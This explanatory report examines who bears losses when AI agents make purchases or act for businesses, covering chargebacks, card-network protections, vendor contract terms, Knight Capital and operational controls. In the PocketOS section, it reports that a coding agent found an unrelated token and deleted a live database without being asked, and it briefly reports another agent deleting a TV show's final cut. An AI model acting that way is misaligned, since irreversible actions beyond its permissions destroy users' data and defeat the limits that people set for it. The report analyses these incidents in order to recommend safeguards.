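Some card issuers have started to block agent payments that leave no record. JPMorgan Chase is blocking agents from shopping with its credit cards when customers simply give them the card details (PYMNTS, *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards*, 2026). American Express told customers in late November that agents that sign in with a customer's own credentials may no longer be able to connect (notice quoted in Slashdot, *Will AI Bots Ever Catch on for Online Shopping?*, 2026). A group of global banks had warned in September that shopping agents could expose card details and weaken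 payment security (Revell, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams, fraud*, 2026). These restrictions push users towards arrangements such as ChatGPT Wallet, which create a token and a record of approval for each purchase. They also protect banks from disputes over agent payments that can't be traced.

### The merchant's side of a chargeback

A chargeback is the reversal of a card payment after the cardholder disputes it. The card issuer takes the money back from the merchant and gives a reason code. The merchant can then accept the loss or send evidence to contest the chargeback. Merchants have a strong incentive to contest, because too many chargebacks can lead to penalties or the loss of their ability to take cards.

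Shopify has long collected and submitted evidence about disputed orders automatically, and merchants can add more. On 25 November 2026, it announced that it now gives merchants additional evidence for chargebacks on orders placed by agents, according to PYMNTS's *Shopify Gives Merchants Proof to Fight Agentic Order Chargebacks* (2026). The announcement came 12 days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet.

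How much such evidence helps depends on what the cardholder alleges. Chargeflow's *User Consent in Agentic Payments*, a guide from a company that sells chargeback services to merchants, notes that disputes over agents' purchases still use the standard Visa and Mastercard codes. The main ones cover fraud, cancelled subscriptions, and goods that were defective or not as described. None of them covers an agent that misunderstood its user, so a user with that complaint has to file it under a code written for something else.

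When a user claims fraud, Chargeflow advises merchants to prove consent for each disputed order by showing what the user delegated, which basket the user approved and which agent placed the order. Setting up an agent does not count as approval of everything it buys. A merchant with all three pieces of evidence should usually win, which is fair because the user did let the agent shop. Visa also lets merchants rebut some fraud claims by pointing to the cardholder's earlier undisputed purchases. Since 24 October 2026, it has counted purchases from more than one merchant, which helps a shop that has never dealt with the cardholder.

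If the user instead says the item did not match its description, proof of consent is mostly irrelevant, because the dispute depends on whether the merchant described the item accurately, as the family's hotel did.

Either way, the user bears the loss from a purchase that was authorised but wrong. Better evidence protects honest merchants from customers who use the fraud code to get out of a purchase they regret. This protection matters because a merchant can't inspect an agent's reasoning and did nothing wrong by filling the order. But the same evidence also blocks some users with a real grievance against their agent, who would otherwise have used the fraud code to recover their money. They are left with a claim against the agent's provider.

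### American Express's promise to pay

American Express announced Agent Purchase Protection on 14 April 2026, along with tools for developers of shopping agents. The company promised to protect eligible customers "from charges related to AI agent error". American Express' *The next generation of commerce* sets out the terms, which are short and provisional.

The card must be a US credit card issued by American Express itself. The agent must be registered with American Express and use its developer tools. Before the purchase, the agent must send American Express the user's "authenticated purchase intent", a statement of what the user wants, which the user has personally confirmed. An error qualifies if the purchase deviates from that statement.

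Before claiming under American Express's protection, the user must try to return the purchase, if possible. A successful claim covers the full price and other reasonable charges that the user directly incurred because of the error. American Express reviews each claim and may refuse one if the user's intent was subjective or impossible to verify, giving "best" and "really nice" as examples. It may also refuse fraudulent claims, and it can change the terms at any time. The user also keeps the ordinary right to dispute a charge.

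American Express added more detail in October about how it will capture intent. In *美國運通公開AI購物授權框架，代買前先確認條件*, 林 (2026) explains that the agent first writes down the cardholder's instructions and limits. The cardholder then proves their identity and confirms what the agent wrote. American Express creates a reference number for the request and a token containing its main limits, and the agent exchanges the token for a restricted payment credential. The token can allow one purchase or several, from a single merchant or from many. American Express also receives a summary of the intended purchase, with irrelevant personal details removed, so it can compare the request with the order before any money moves. It will therefore see more about the intended purchase than the payment half of Mastercard's record would show.

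American Express says the system should address risks such as misread instructions and agents changing the basket after the user has confirmed it.

The protection does not seem to have started. In April the company said it would offer it "in the future". Cover depends partly on agents being registered, and the technical specification for registration was still unfinished. In mid-October, 林 reported that the protection was still a plan, with no full terms and no list of registered agents. ChatGPT Wallet became the first outside service to use the new tools when it launched in November. On 2 December American Express announced that the wallet was reaching more of its cardholders. The company said purchases would carry each card's existing benefits and protections, according to *ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders* (Apetrei, 2026).

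Even if the new protection applied to ChatGPT Wallet, users would rarely need it. They approve the final basket before each purchase, so the basket is the intent they have confirmed, and the agent could deviate from it only by buying something else afterwards. The protection becomes valuable when users stop approving each purchase, which the networks expect but have not yet widely allowed.

American Express has commercial reasons to be the first to promise refunds for agents' mistakes. Luke Gebb, its head of innovation, told Fortune that the company already has a process for handling disputes, that agents will improve, and that confident customers will spend more through its network (Kubinec (2026), in *American Express releases tools to build AI payments*). He also joked that agentic commerce had probably produced as many press releases as transactions. His colleague Judy Nguyen said on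 a conference panel in April that agents were mostly making repeat and low-value purchases, and predicted this would continue for another 12 to 18 months, Payments Dive reported. Refunding such small purchases costs the company little, and it can learn how often agents fail before customers trust them with expensive purchases such as holidays.

American Express can also make this promise more easily because it both runs the network and issues many of the cards on it, so it can decide to absorb a loss itself. Visa and Mastercard issue no cards. To make a similar promise, they would have to agree with thousands of banks on whether the cardholder's bank, the merchant's bank or the agent's provider should fund it.

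### The holiday under those terms

If the protection is in force and the family used an eligible card and a registered agent, the three faults lead to different results, and each result depends on what the family confirmed.

The family's strongest claim is for the flights, because the deviation is obvious if they confirmed 12 June and the agent booked 19 June. They would first have to ask the airline for a refund, which it would presumably refuse because the seats were non-refundable. American Express would then owe the full fare. "Other reasonable charges" might include a cancellation fee, but it is less clear whether the phrase covers the extra cost of booking new flights at the last minute. The full terms will need to specify this.

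If the agent wrote 19 June in the summary and the family confirmed it, the purchase matches the authenticated intent and the claim fails, even though the loss and the kind of mistake are the same. The protection treats the two cases differently because American Express can check a purchase against a confirmed record but has no reliable way to check it against what the family meant. A user who talks to the agent at length and then taps "confirm" may not realise that a later claim depends on the summary they confirmed.

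The hotel claim would probably fail. If the family never mentioned distance, the agent did not deviate from their instructions. If they confirmed "near the beach", American Express could call the condition subjective. "Within a ten-minute walk of the beach" would be easy to verify, and a hotel 40 minutes away would clearly break it. Customers are therefore better protected when they write specific, verifiable instructions, though many will use an agent precisely to avoid that work.

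The missing bags would be covered only if the family had confirmed that the fare must include checked baggage. The agent would then have deviated from the request by accepting the airline's counteroffer, even though the airline did nothing improper. The terms cover the full transaction amount, but a family that still wants to fly needs only the cost of adding the bags. American Express could reasonably pay that amount as a charge resulting from the error. If the confirmed request said only "flights for four, under $5,000", the family would have to pay for the bags.

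The family could therefore recover for all three faults or for none. A good agent would improve the family's chances by asking about dates, distance and baggage before drafting the summary. The provider has mixed incentives to build an agent that asks, because more questions make the service less convenient and American Express pays for the errors under these terms.

### The chip-card precedent

Card networks have changed who pays for a loss before, and the best-known example is the EMV liability shift. EMV is the technical standard for chip cards, named after Europay, Mastercard and Visa. The data on a magnetic stripe stays the same, so a criminal who copies it can make a working duplicate card. A chip produces a new code for each payment, so a copied code can't be used for the next one.

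Chips worked only if banks issued chip cards and shops bought terminals that could read them, and in the United States neither was keen to pay. The bank that issued a card generally bore the cost of counterfeit fraud in shops, so a shop that bought new terminals was mostly saving the bank's money. From October 2015, the major networks moved the loss to the merchant's side if a criminal used a counterfeit copy of a chip card at a terminal that could not read chips. The bank still paid if it had never issued a chip card or if both sides had the technology. The networks extended the deadline for petrol stations several times, eventually to April 2021, because replacing the card readers in fuel pumps was expensive.

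The new rule largely did what the networks wanted. Visa reported that counterfeit fraud at US merchants that had upgraded to chips fell 76% between September 2015 and December 2018. That figure excludes merchants that had not upgraded, where criminals could still use copied stripes.

Fraud also moved online, where purchases don't use the chip. According to the Federal Reserve's study of payments fraud, fraud on in-person card payments fell from about $3.7 billion in 2015 to $2.9 billion in 2016, while fraud on remote card payments rose by more, from about $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion. Online shopping was growing anyway, so the chip rule did not cause all of the increase, but Britain had seen the same pattern after a European liability shift in 2005. British losses from remote card fraud more than doubled between 2004 and 2008. Counterfeit losses on British cards also rose over those years,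 because criminals used the copies in countries that still relied on the magnetic stripe.

Under the networks' rules for online payments, if a merchant has the card issuer verify the buyer's identity, for example with a code or a fingerprint check in the bank's app, the loss from a later fraud claim generally moves from the merchant to the issuer. A signed mandate could fit easily into this arrangement. A merchant that received a valid mandate would be protected if the cardholder later claimed never to have given permission, while a merchant that accepted an agent's order without one would bear the risk.

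### Could a similar rule cover bad judgement?

The chip rule was easy to apply because the transaction data showed whether the terminal could read a chip, and therefore who was at fault. The party that paid could also avoid future losses by buying equipment that already existed. But when an agent chooses the wrong hotel, no field in the payment record shows the mistake, and the provider cannot buy equipment that stops the agent from choosing a hotel the family doesn't want.

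A network could still apply the idea to errors that software can check. It could require the provider's system to compare every basket with the signed conditions before it pays. If the mandate specified 12 June and the ticket was for 19 June, the provider would bear the loss, because it could have prevented the error with a simple comparison. The data alone would show the failure, as it does with chips, so nobody would need to ask why the agent made the mistake. A similar rule could apply to merchants, so that an airline would bear the loss if an agent missed a baggage allowance that the airline had failed to state in a form agents can read.

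This would have been hard to enforce a few years ago, because networks had contracts with banks, and through them with merchants, but usually not with the companies that make shopping software. Registration creates a direct contract with those companies, so a network that can already fine a platform for poor records could also make it pay for a purchase that breaks a signed condition.

Losses would probably move to whatever this rule did not cover, as they did with the chip rule. A provider that had to pay for every broken condition would have a reason to record fewer conditions, or to ask the user to approve the final basket and so take responsibility for it. Networks could limit this by setting a minimum list of conditions for each kind of purchase, such as dates, refundability and baggage for flights. The list would work well for standard products, where most buyers care about the same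 few things.

It would not help much with the hotel. Someone could add a field for distance from the beach, but the next family might complain about noise, a steep hill or a pool that closes in June. When nobody wrote a preference down, a network would have to either refund disappointed users on their word, which invites abuse, or judge each case on its facts. American Express avoids this choice by reserving the right in its terms to refuse such claims. The other networks have made no promise that would require them to do either.

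## How do contracts divide the risk between provider, business and customer?

Under the large AI companies' standard terms, most of the loss from an agent's bad decision stays with whoever deployed the agent. A model developer sells to a provider, the provider to a deployer, and the deployer to its customers. At each sale, the seller promises little about what the agent will decide and usually limits its liability to about a year's fees. A business with enough bargaining power can negotiate better terms, but it can't enforce them against a customer or stranger who never agreed to them. A deployer may therefore owe an outsider the full loss and recover only a small part of it from its supplier.

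### What users agree to

A family that gets nothing from the airline or the bank may still have a claim against the agent's provider. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, the day ChatGPT Wallet launched, give such a claim little support. Under the terms, the user decides what access and instructions to give a dot and is responsible for its actions and purchases. They must also provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", monitor the account, and promptly report errors to the bank or payment provider. But the bank will usually treat the purchase as authorised, so reporting it may achieve nothing.

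Microsoft's terms for its consumer assistant, Copilot, effective 24 October 2025, are blunter (Microsoft, 2025). They make the user "solely responsible" for any action Copilot takes at the user's request and for its consequences. Microsoft refers product complaints to the merchant and payment complaints to the bank. It also describes Copilot as "for entertainment purposes only", although people can use it to shop. If someone else brings a claim over how a user used Copilot, the user must cover Microsoft's costs. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) also make users responsible for the actions its software takes for them.

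Some shops' terms put the risk on the customer. Instacart, a grocery-delivery company, warns that customers connect outside automated systems at their own risk because such tools may "act inconsistently with your intent", according to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms.

A clause that makes the user responsible does not necessarily excuse a careless provider. The liability cap, which limits how much one party can owe another, often matters more. OpenAI's consumer terms set the cap at $100 or the user's payments over the past 12 months, whichever is greater, according to ConductAtlas. Someone who has paid $20 a month for a year could recover at most $240 for a ruined $5,000 holiday, unless local consumer law overrides the cap.

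### Terms between businesses

Suppose the travel start-up builds its booking agent on a model it licenses from Anthropic. Before the start-up uses the model's output, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which ConductAtlas dates to 17 June 2025, require it to judge whether the output suits its purpose and whether a person should review it. An agent that books the flight itself leaves no time for that review unless the start-up builds in a pause.

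Anthropic supplies the model "as is", with no warranty that its output is accurate, and makes the start-up responsible for all activity under the start-up's account. It excludes liability for lost profits, revenue and data, and caps its remaining liability at the fees the start-up paid in the previous 12 months. These limits apply even if Anthropic was negligent.

OpenAI promised slightly more in the May 2025 version of its business agreement, which it replaced on 1 January 2026. It warranted that its services would broadly work as its documentation described. It also removed the cap on its liability for gross negligence and wilful misconduct, but that exception would not cover an ordinary booking error. ConductAtlas reports that the newer version keeps a cap of 12 months' payments.

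The same May 2025 agreement required the customer to indemnify OpenAI (meaning cover its losses) when outsiders brought claims over any application the customer had built. The liability cap did not apply to these losses. If the start-up's agent damaged a stranger's records and the stranger sued OpenAI, the start-up could have owed OpenAI the full cost. But if a fault in the model cost the start-up money, OpenAI would normally have owed it no more than a year's fees.

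Anthropic's version is narrower, covering claims about the customer's data or about uses that break Anthropic's rules. According to ConductAtlas, Google extended its own on 12 October 2026, expressly applying its usage restrictions to AI agents and requiring customers to indemnify it for breaches involving agents.

Liability caps are much lower for products still in testing, as new agent features often are. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit its liability for beta services to $1,000 or 12 months' fees, whichever is less. Google Cloud will pay at most $25,000 for most losses from a pre-release product. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement accepted no liability for beta services.

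Companies that sit between developers and customers often offer the same kinds of protection as the developers. In June 2026, Linear's *Terms of Service Changes* (2026) announced that the software company would defend customers against intellectual-property claims and that its liability caps would limit customers' liability as well as its own. Both changes help customers, but neither would cover losses from an agent's bad decision.

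### Why the copyright indemnity does not help

The developers accept much more of the risk from copyright claims. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all promise to defend paying business customers against claims that a model's output infringes someone else's intellectual property, and to cover what the customer owes as a result. Anthropic's liability cap does not apply to this promise.

The indemnity does not cover a flight booked for the wrong weekend, because that mistake infringes nobody's copyright. Extending the indemnity to every kind of legal claim would not solve the problem either, because it pays only when an outsider makes a claim against the customer. If a business's agent buys the wrong stock, the business loses its own money, and there may be no outside claim.

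Customers that use agents can also lose their copyright protection. OpenAI withdraws it if the customer ignored the relevant safety features or combined the output with other companies' products, which an agent connected to a company's own databases and tools may do routinely. Microsoft's version requires customers to follow its published safeguards, according to the licensing consultancy SAMexpert.

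The developers have a reasonable case for covering only copyright claims. How they train a model largely determines whether it reproduces a protected photograph, but whether it makes a bad purchase also depends on the deployer's instructions, data and tools, which the developers don't control. This argument is weaker when the model misread a clear instruction, because the deployer can't inspect or repair the model.

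### Losses that follow from the mistake

Most of these contracts also exclude consequential loss, meaning loss that arises from the buyer's particular circumstances and not directly from the failure. The distinction goes back to *Hadley v Baxendale*, an English case from 1854. A carrier was late delivering a mill's broken crankshaft to the engineers making a new one, and the mill stood idle while it waited. The court refused to award the mill its lost profits because a carrier would not ordinarily expect a late delivery to stop a mill. A seller who knew of the buyer's special circumstances could still be liable, so sellers began to exclude such losses by contract.

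This exclusion can prevent the customer from recovering most of the loss caused by an agent's mistake. On a narrow view, the direct loss from a poor service is the difference in value between the service the customer paid for and the one it received, which is rarely more than the fee. Unsaleable stock, missed sales and staff time spent fixing the mistake would all count as indirect. The customer can reply that the agent's whole job was to place orders, so the cost of a wrong order is a direct loss. This is a good argument, but relying on it after a large loss would be risky.

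Anthropic's terms explicitly exclude lost profits, lost data and the cost of substitute goods, which makes the argument harder. A careful buyer therefore asks for the contract to list the losses it treats as direct. For a purchasing agent, the list might include the price of unwanted goods, return freight and the cost of restoring a damaged database.

### A $900,000 mistake

Suppose a kitchenware wholesaler pays a provider $60,000 a year for a purchasing agent. The agent mistakes a quantity in single items for a quantity in cases and orders far too much of a seasonal product. The wholesaler loses $380,000 by selling the surplus at a discount and spends $70,000 on freight and storage. The surplus also ties up its cash and warehouse space, so it runs out of its best-selling lines and misses $450,000 in profit, which brings the total loss to $900,000.

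The table assumes that a court would treat the first two items as direct losses and the missed profit as consequential.

| What the contract provides | Provider pays | Wholesaler bears |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The provider broke no promise | $0 | $900,000 |
| The provider is liable, with a cap of 12 months' fees and no claim for lost profit | $60,000 | $840,000 |
| The cap is five times annual fees, with no claim for lost profit | $300,000 | $600,000 |
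| The cap is $1 million for this kind of failure, with no claim for lost profit | $450,000 | $450,000 |
| The cap is $1 million, and the wholesaler can claim lost profit | $900,000 | $0 |

Even if the cap is raised to $1 million, the wholesaler still bears half the loss unless it also negotiates away the exclusion of lost profit. The size of the cap makes no difference if the provider broke no promise, which is likely when it sold the agent "as is".

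The timing of the mistake can matter too, because many caps depend on the fees the customer has actually paid in the previous 12 months. If the wholesaler pays monthly and the agent makes this mistake after three months, the cap is only $15,000.

The provider is understandably reluctant to offer the terms in the last row, since $900,000 is 15 years of the wholesaler's fees. It might hope to recover some of the money from the model developer, but their contract also has a cap and excludes lost profit. A single flaw in the model could also cause similar mistakes for dozens of customers in one week. A provider that accepted high caps for all of them could go bankrupt, and the customers would then collect little.

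### The clauses lawyers propose

The law firm FKKS thinks many of the first big disputes over agents may be between businesses and their vendors. Buyers can ask vendors to indemnify them for an agent's unauthorised actions, privacy violations and malfunctions. Vendors can disclaim liability and make human oversight a condition of the contract. A buyer that accepts this condition and then lets the agent run overnight without supervision may lose its claim for whatever goes wrong.

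A more useful starting point is a clause that defines what the agent may do, with whom, up to what amount, and when it must ask a person. If the contract says that the agent will not order more than three months' stock, a wholesaler disputing an order only has to show that it exceeded that limit, rather than argue that it showed poor judgement. Providers generally don't mind businesses setting such limits, but they resist guaranteeing that the agent will obey them. Businesses may also resist narrow limits, because an agent that keeps asking for permission saves them less work.

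A spending limit makes a higher liability cap easier to negotiate. A provider whose software blocks orders above a daily total of $50,000 can estimate the cost of one day's failure and may agree to cover it. A spending limit works less well for an agent that edits databases, because deleting a customer's records spends no money at the time, so the limit doesn't block it.

Another clause requires both sides to keep evidence. According to the law firm FBT Gibbons, disputes over agents will often depend on records of five things: what the user asked for, what permissions were in force when the agent acted, how the agent reached its decision, what terms the merchant presented, and how the payment was authorised. The provider, the merchant and the payment company may each hold only some of these records. A contract can require the provider to keep its records for a fixed period and hand them over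 within days of a complaint. A full trace, the step-by-step record of the agent's actions and tool calls, could prove the customer's case, but providers may object that it is expensive to store and could reveal trade secrets.

The wholesaler should get this promise before it cancels its contract. Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, OpenAI would normally delete a customer's content within 30 days of the agreement ending. A customer that ended its contract after a loss could therefore lose evidence it needed.

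Clauses on model changes cover the risk that an update will make a working agent perform worse. The May 2025 agreement required OpenAI to notify customers if an update materially reduced what a service could do, and gave them five business days to decide whether to leave. But an update can improve a model overall and still make it more willing to accept substitute products. A stronger clause would name the model version, require notice of any replacement, and let the deployer test the new version before switching. Model developers resist keeping old versions running because doing so is expensive. A provider that licenses its model from a developer can't safely promise customers more notice than the developer gives it.

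Buyers also ask for higher caps only for named failures, such as exceeding a spending limit or continuing to act after an order to stop. Technology companies already accept something similar for failures they consider their own responsibility. For example, OpenAI's May 2025 agreement allowed claims for consequential loss if the company breached its security or confidentiality obligations. Providers will resist treating an agent's decisions this way, though FBT Gibbons suggests that some platforms may accept capped liability for agent errors to win users' trust. American Express's planned protection is based on similar reasoning.

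Service credits, which reduce the next bill when a service misses an agreed target, are easier to obtain. If the wholesaler's agent makes too many errors in a month, a 10% credit would save the wholesaler $500. The wholesaler would not have to prove any loss, and repeated credits would be a useful warning. Providers like credits because they are cheap, and often want them to be the customer's only remedy for poor performance. A buyer should refuse that condition, because it could leave the wholesaler, for example, with the $500 instead of a claim for the $900,000.

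Finally, a deployer can require the provider to carry insurance. This matters most when the provider is a small start-up, which may have no other way to pay a large claim, though it may object to the cost of the policy. But liability insurance pays only what the provider owes. If the contract caps the provider's liability at $60,000, a $1 million policy doesn't let the deployer recover more than that. The policy may also exclude AI losses altogether.

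### What outsourcing contracts offer

Businesses have long outsourced work that requires judgement, such as payroll and customer service, giving suppliers access to their systems and letting suppliers' staff make decisions in their name. Large outsourcing contracts therefore already contain most of the clauses that lawyers propose for agents. They define the work, set performance targets with service credits, give the customer a right to audit, and require both sides to approve important changes. They commonly set a general liability cap and a higher one for failures such as data breaches. Some also let the customer run the service itself if the supplier fails badly.

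The British broadcaster BSkyB hired the technology company EDS to build a customer-service system under a contract that capped EDS's liability at £30 million. In 2010 an English court found that EDS had lied about how long the work would take, and held that the cap did not protect it from a claim for deceit. The case settled for £318 million. A provider that knowingly exaggerates how well its agent follows instructions could also lose the protection of its cap, although most sales talk is too vague to support a claim for deceit.

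The comparison with outsourcing has weaknesses. Lawyers may spend months negotiating an outsourcing deal worth tens of millions, whereas a business buying a $60,000 agent may have to accept the provider's standard terms. An outsourcing company can retrain or replace a careless employee, but a provider that licenses its model from a developer has to wait for the developer to fix it. Performance targets suit work in which each mistake costs little. A call centre that handles 98% of calls correctly may be doing well, but a purchasing agent that gets 98% of orders right could still make one $900,000 mistake.

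Even customers who pay for expert help may not get the kind of protection found in outsourcing contracts. Microsoft promises that its consultants will work professionally but, according to SAMexpert, makes no promises about the code or designs they deliver. The customer is responsible for testing that material and for recovering if it fails.

### People outside the contract

A contract generally binds only the people who agree to it. If the wholesaler's agent promises a restaurant 200 pans at a mistaken price, the restaurant has no contract with the provider or the model developer, but it can hold the wholesaler to the sale unless the price was so low that the restaurant should have realised it was a mistake. The $60,000 cap limits what the provider owes the wholesaler, not what the wholesaler owes the restaurant. An airline in Air Canada's position would have to pay its passenger first,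 and could then recover from its chatbot supplier only what their contract allowed.

The wholesaler can put a cap in its terms of sale, but the cap binds the restaurant only if the restaurant accepts those terms. If the restaurant also uses an agent, and only the agent saw the terms, it is not settled whether the restaurant agreed to them, according to FKKS.

People who are not party to the contract can sometimes sue the supplier directly. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a US federal court let job applicants pursue discrimination claims against Workday, which supplied AI screening tools to employers, on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. Workday's contracts with the employers could determine which of them ultimately paid, but could not take away the applicants' claims.

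A user's permission doesn't bind outsiders either. In March 2026 a federal court in California granted a preliminary injunction against Comet, a shopping agent from the AI company Perplexity that logged in to people's Amazon accounts at their request. The court found that Amazon was likely to succeed because Comet had the users' permission but not Amazon's. The case then went to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. If the ruling stands, a provider could follow its customer's instructions exactly and still be liable to the shop.

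## How should a business run an agent that can commit it?

A business that can't pass the losses from an agent's mistakes on to the agent's provider has to prevent those mistakes or keep them small. The most useful controls are limits that the agent can't change, applied at the last point before an action takes effect. Stockbrokers learned this from their own trading software more than a decade ago.

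### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a US broker whose orders made up about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its software made unwanted trades for about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock-market regulator, traces the loss to one server that was missed during a software update.

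Knight's order router split each customer order (the "parent") into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. An old function in the router, Power Peg, counted the shares bought or sold and stopped sending child orders once the parent was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting step to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg, which could no longer detect when a parent order was complete.

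In late July 2012 Knight installed new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders. The new code reused an on-off setting that had once activated Power Peg. A technician copied the code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. When the market opened on 1 August, orders carrying the reused setting reached the eighth server and started Power Peg. The router turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

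From about 8:01 that morning, before the market opened at 9:30, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". These could have warned Knight of the problem, but they weren't designed as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The limit wasn't connected to the router, so exceeding it didn't block any orders. The monitoring screen didn't display the limits, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

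Technicians then tried to repair the router while it was still trading by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers, which started Power Peg on those as well. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect the system. By the time it stopped, the firm had bought about $3.5 billion of shares and sold short (sold without owning) about $3.15 billion.

Ten months earlier, Knight had lost a smaller sum, nearly $7.5 million, when one of its trading desks accidentally used data from a weekend test. The firm fixed that desk's system but didn't ask whether its other systems could also send bad orders.

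### What the market access rule requires

The SEC had already adopted a rule against this kind of failure. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, which applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange, including those that let customers send orders through their connection.

*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires a broker's systems to reject an order before it reaches the market if it would take the customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital limit. They must also reject orders that look like duplicates or have an unreasonable price or size. The limits apply to running totals as well as single orders. This matters because a child order from Knight's router could look ordinary, but millions of them together were dangerous.

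The broker must keep these financial checks under its "direct and exclusive control" rather than leave them to the customer, because the broker will owe the money if the customer can't pay. It may assign some of the legal-compliance checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker, but it remains responsible for them.

At least once a year, the broker must review whether the controls work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. *Market Access Rule*, guidance from FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, describes periodic testing as the basis for that certificate. The certificate that Knight's chief executive signed in March 2012 said only that Knight had "processes" to comply, because of a drafting error he didn't notice. The reviews behind it had mainly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen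 if the router malfunctioned.

Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case the SEC (2013) brought under the rule. The rule had applied to the firm for about a year before the failure, so a legal duty to have controls was not enough to prevent it. Knight checked orders carefully as they entered the router but hardly at all as they left.

### Cancelling trades and pausing the market

Stock exchanges can cancel a trade as "clearly erroneous" if its price was too far from a reference price, such as the previous sale price. Under the US rules in 2012, the usual threshold was 10% for a stock priced at $25 or less and 3% for one above $50. A broker normally had 30 minutes to ask for a cancellation. If an incident affected 20 or more stocks, the threshold rose to 30%, so fewer of the trades could be cancelled.

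The SEC found that prices moved by more than 10% in 37 of the stocks, but the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six, which left Knight with most of its losses. That was fair to the people on the other side of the trades, who had acted in good faith and might already have resold the shares.

Exchanges also pause trading. Since 2013, US exchanges have kept each stock's price within a band around its average over the previous five minutes, usually 5% either way for large companies. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock stops for five minutes. The pause gives people time to find out what is wrong. But only a large price move triggers it, so a firm can still lose a lot of money in stocks that barely move.

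Ordinary commerce has no exchange to do either job. When the kitchenware wholesaler's agent confuses single items with cases, no intermediary can cancel the order with the manufacturer. Even an exchange needs a rule its members accepted in advance, as Quoine found when it reversed B2C2's trades and lost in court. The wholesaler could write such a rule into its supply contracts, for example a right to cancel within 24 hours any order more than five times the usual size. A supplier that has to start production immediately would probably want a fee for this right.

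### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's live database. The founder, Jer Crane, gives a detailed account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which he wrote before he knew whether he would get the data back.

The agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when a login credential failed to match. The agent tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. To do so, it searched for a token (a digital key) and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed its holder to delete data. The agent sent one command, and nine seconds later the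 live database was gone. Railway's system did not ask for confirmation. It also stored the volume's backups on the volume itself, so they were deleted too. The most recent backup stored elsewhere was three months old.

The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

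Railway recovered the data within days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Railway already kept volumes deleted through its website for 48 hours in case the customer had made a mistake, but deletion commands sent by software took effect at once. It has since applied the 48-hour delay to both. Abdelwahab explains on the company's blog that Railway's system had treated the agent like any other program with a valid token. Like Knight, Railway had received an earlier warning. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on its support forum, a customer asked for help after the same command deleted a volume on 13 April. An employee replied that the deletion was permanent.

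When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it generated a list of the rules it had broken, including one against running irreversible commands the user hadn't requested. Crane calls this a confession. A model's explanation is weak evidence of what caused its behaviour, but Crane says the rules match those Cursor and his company had set. These were prompt instructions, which make an action less likely but don't block it. Crane mostly blames Cursor and Railway. He has a good case that the token's powers should have been disclosed, but PocketOS had also left the token where an agent could read it and had no recent backup elsewhere.

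*AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) reports a similar loss in October 2026, when an agent deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality competition. The agent had access to the production server, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. Whatever the agent was trying to do, read-only access to the finished episodes would have prevented the loss, and a copy on a separate system would have made it a minor problem.

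### Before the agent starts

These failures suggest that any business using an agent should first define the agent's role, limit its permissions and spending, and choose reversible actions where possible. It should decide when a person must approve an action only after taking these steps, because they limit the loss even if everyone later misses a mistake. The business also needs records, a way to stop the agent and undo its work, a list of people to notify, and a regular comparison of what the agent did with what the business wanted.

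For the wholesaler, the role might be to restock existing products from approved suppliers, with the same three-month stock limit it might put in its contract. This prevents purchases that nobody had in mind when they installed the agent, and it gives the ordering software something definite to check. Suppose the wholesaler wanted 500 pans and the agent ordered 500 cases of 24, or 12,000 pans. If the wholesaler sells 400 a month, that is 30 months' supply, and the software can reject the order without knowing why the agent made the mistake. The role takes time to write and keep current, and it will also rule out some bargains. For routine work, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, suggests going further and making the agent follow a fixed procedure rather than plan every step itself.

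Permissions should cover only that role. IMDA recommends giving each agent its own identity, only the tools and data it needs, and no more authority than the person delegating to it has. If Crane's token had worked only for web addresses, the agent's attempt to delete the database would have failed. Narrow permissions take staff time, because someone has to set them up and deal with legitimate tasks that they block. Impatient employees may also lend the agent their own passwords, which removes the protection.

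An agent needs a limit on its total spending over time as well as on each order. An agent that can spend $5,000 at a time could place 20 orders in an hour and commit $100,000. A daily limit of $50,000 would prevent this if it counted orders the supplier hasn't yet invoiced. Knight had position limits for some of its trading groups, but they didn't count outstanding orders. The limits also have to be in the ordering or payment system, where the agent can't alter them, because an instruction in the prompt can fail, as it did at PocketOS. These limits will occasionally delay an urgent order.

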